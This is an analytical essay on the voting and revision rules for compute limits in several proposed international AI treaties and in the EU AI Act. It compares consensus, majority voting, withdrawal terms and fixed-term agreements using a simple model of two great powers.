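The draft makes some small changes harder than large ones. The Secretariat needs the votes of ten Council members, or two-thirds, to exempt a particular activity, such as medical research, from the limit. Raising the limit for everyone could take only six votes. A majority too small to approve an exemption might therefore prefer to raise the limit for everyone, if the Secretariat agreed to propose it.

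*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls its numbers best guesses and suggests that a real treaty might keep such details outside the main text. Moving the compute limit to an annex could make it harder to revise under this draft, because the conference of all the parties adopts and revises annexes on the Council's recommendation. The conference would then be an additional veto player, though it would be absorbed, adding no further obstacle to revision, if its median member's position lay between those of the Council's median member and the Secretariat.

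Changing the voting rules is much harder than changing the limit. Under Article XIV of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any party may propose an amendment, but the parties consider it only if a third of them agree. Every party must then accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A great power that lost several votes on the limit could not win back a veto without the consent of the states that had outvoted it.

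The 24-hour deadline suggests that speed was the priority, and the majority rule is faster than consensus because a hostile government can delay an ordinary change by only a day. But the United States and China are unlikely to accept such a rule. Scher and colleagues point out that the permanent members of the Security Council, and other states with large economies and armies, will join only if an agreement suits their interests. Here each would have one vote in 15 on a limit that mainly restricts its own industry.

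### A stricter and a more permissive power

The two drafts can be compared by placing possible limits on a line. Suppose the limit is 24, a stricter great power has an ideal point of 23, and a more permissive one has an ideal point of 25. The official who makes the proposal shares one of these ideal points.

In the council of two, the stricter power accepts limits from 22 to 24 and the permissive power accepts limits from 24 to 26, so 24 is the only limit both accept. In the council of 15, when everyone votes, the median member decides the outcome, and each great power has only one vote.

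| Council | Strict proposer | Permissive proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, consensus | 24 | 24 |
| Fifteen members, median at 23.5 | 23 | 24 |
| Fifteen members, median at 24.5 | 24 | 25 |

Both powers are sure to get 24 under consensus. Under majority voting, each might get its ideal point or end up two steps away from it, depending on who holds the elected seats and who runs the Secretariat. Countries fill half of the elected seats every year, so a limit could pass one year and fail the next.

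An emergency cut to 23 shows the same difference. In the council of two, it lapses after thirty days because the permissive power prefers 24. In the council of 15, it becomes permanent if the median member prefers 23.5 and lapses if that member prefers 24.5.

A government that did not know which of the two powers it would resemble could compare the voting rules by average loss, measured as the squared distance from a power's preferred limit. Consensus at 24 gives each power a loss of 1. Majority voting gives an average loss of 1.5 if its four outcomes are equally likely, so consensus is better. The ranking reverses if the stricter power uses its inspectors to hold everyone to 23, because the loss under consensus is then 0 for that power and 4 for the other, an average of 2.

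The other change is drift in the ideal points. After two years of threefold annual savings in compute, they are all about one step lower, at 22 and 24 for the two powers. The permissive power is now content with 24 and vetoes any cut, so the stricter power has a loss of 4 and the average loss is 2. If the council of 15 first votes on the limit then, a strict proposer gets 22 or 23, a permissive one leaves it at 24, and the average loss is 1.75. The advantage of consensus therefore lasts only while the limit keeps roughly the meaning it had when the states agreed on it, which would be longer if progress were slower.

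These figures apply only if an outvoted power obeys. Suppose the council of 15 cuts the limit to 23, two steps from the permissive power's ideal point of 25. If that power can leave and train at 25 while the others keep their limit, it will stay only if leaving harms it at least as much as a limit two steps from its ideal point. If its departure would destroy the treaty, and having no treaty is equivalent to a limit of 28, it will stay even if leaving does it no other harm, since 28 is three steps from its ideal point.

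Scher and colleagues try to make leaving burdensome. A state must give 12 months' notice, during which it must send its large chip clusters abroad or make them unusable. It also remains exposed to Protective Actions. A small state might be unable to escape these terms, but the United States or China could ignore them. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as kill switches that would let each of the two powers shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

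### Yearly reviews and no voting rule

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the first draft treaties with a compute limit. It would forbid AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the prohibition threshold Miotti and his co-authors proposed in 2025. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The treaty text recognises that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, and Miotti concludes in his summary that the limit will have to come down.

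The draft does not specify how the conference would lower the compute limit. It sets no voting majority, does not list who may propose a change, and has no clause on what applies if the review ends without agreement. General treaty law would therefore apply, and a new limit would bind only the states that accepted it. In the two-power example, the permissive power would end with a limit of 24, whatever the stricter power did.

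Miotti intended to fill part of the gap later. The parties would negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would adjust the limit and could lift it given compelling evidence that people could build superhuman AI safely. But the same negotiation would set the agency's voting rules, and there would be nobody to adjust the limit until the talks succeeded. A state that liked the existing limit would have reason to let the talks drag on.

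Miotti aimed to supply a template when few concrete drafts existed, which makes the omission easier to excuse. The treaty would also be easy to bring into force, since it takes effect 60 days after the second ratification. Each party may withdraw on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests, and nothing in the draft requires a withdrawing party to give up its chips. Leaving is therefore a realistic alternative to a stricter limit for the permissive power, so the others would have to offer terms it preferred to waiting six months and leaving.

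### The threshold that the European Commission can change

The European Union's AI Act is the closest existing equivalent to these clauses, though it regulates large models rather than forbidding them. Under Article 51, the Commission may change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP by a delegated act, a kind of regulation it can adopt on its own. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

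An objection needs a majority of all the members of Parliament, 361 out of 720, or a qualified majority in the Council. In the Council, that means 20 of the 27 member states with 65% of the population. The usual 15 states are not enough, because the Council isn't acting on a Commission proposal when it objects. The old threshold stays if an objection succeeds or if the Commission proposes no change. Neither a single government nor the kind of minority that can block ordinary EU laws can therefore stop the Commission from raising or lowering the threshold.

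The Commission can set the threshold at any level that neither a majority of Parliament nor a qualified majority of governments would reject. This makes its position stronger than that of the technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues, where a single objection from either power can block a change.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power. Otherwise it lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal.

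The Commission does not appear to have used this power, and the threshold is still 10^25. Raising it to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would need only a delegated act. This arrangement suits a threshold that triggers paperwork and testing, but governments would probably be less willing to let an executive body change the threshold for a prohibition this way. A new treaty body would also not be subject to courts that can annul its acts, as the Commission is.

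### Agreements that end unless the parties extend them

The drafts so far leave the limit in force when the parties disagree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would have to agree to these conditions. If they couldn't, they might extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

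Finke does not say what happens if the parties also disagree about the extension. The agreement would presumably lapse, since it is due to end after five years. He assumes that China and the NATO members, 33 states in all, would sign, and his main version needs all of them to agree. Any one of them could then end the agreement by refusing to extend it. In the two-power example, the permissive power accepts an extension at 24 only if it regards a lapse as at least as bad as a limit of 26. Finke suggests naming a smaller group whose consent would be enough if unanimity looked too unlikely, which would protect the agreement from its least committed members.

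Finke requires the parties' consent because they will differ in how seriously they take the risks, and an organisation acting alone might set conditions that are too lax or too strict. He chose a temporary agreement because nobody can yet define when AI development would be safe. He modelled it on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which states first agreed to study the problem and settled the binding measures later. In his version, the restrictions apply from the start and states decide later how to relax them.

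Finke also sees drawbacks in a fixed term. Developers who expect the limit to expire can prepare for its end, and the renewal gives interested parties a date to lobby around. The history of the New START nuclear arms treaty supports his caution. The United States and Russia extended it for five years only two days before it was due to expire, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. None of the agreements Finke surveyed set criteria for ending the treaty altogether, so his scheme would be new in that respect.

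Finke's notice period for withdrawal is four months, compared with six in Miotti's draft and 12 in that of Scher and colleagues. He worries that a state outside the agreement might catch up, and members need to be able to respond within about four months, the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. A short notice period also makes it easier for a member to leave just because it lost an argument about the limit. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically develop frontier AI.

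### Votes in proportion to investment

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project led by the United States to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP outside the project without its approval, and the project could change that limit.

Votes depend on shares in the project. The United States holds 52%, the other founding members together hold 15%, countries in good standing receive 10%, and later members can buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds, and the list of these includes amending the treaty, releasing a model and enforcing the agreements, but not changing the compute threshold.

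The United States could therefore tighten or loosen the threshold alone, and the other members could do neither without it. They might argue that the threshold is part of the treaty, so changing it would be an amendment and require two-thirds. The United States and the other founders together have 67%, just enough to pass an amendment. All shareholders other than the United States have a combined 48%, so the United States can also block every major decision.

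Companies may buy shares but get no votes. If vote shares count only the voting shares, and companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States could meet the two-thirds requirement alone, because its 52 points would be two-thirds of the remaining 78. Forethought's main proposal also requires the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members, so any four of the nine founders it suggests could block a major decision. The draft treaty text in the appendix leaves this condition out.

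Forethought's reasons are feasibility and speed. The United States leads in AI and might otherwise go ahead alone, so it would probably not join a project it could not control. The other members would get real influence over the most important decisions. The weak point for them is that they would not control the threshold, which restricts their own developers. Their leverage would come partly from hardware, because the project's data centres would be spread across the founding countries and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. A founder that lost a vote on the threshold could not reverse the result, but it might be able to stop the project's own training.
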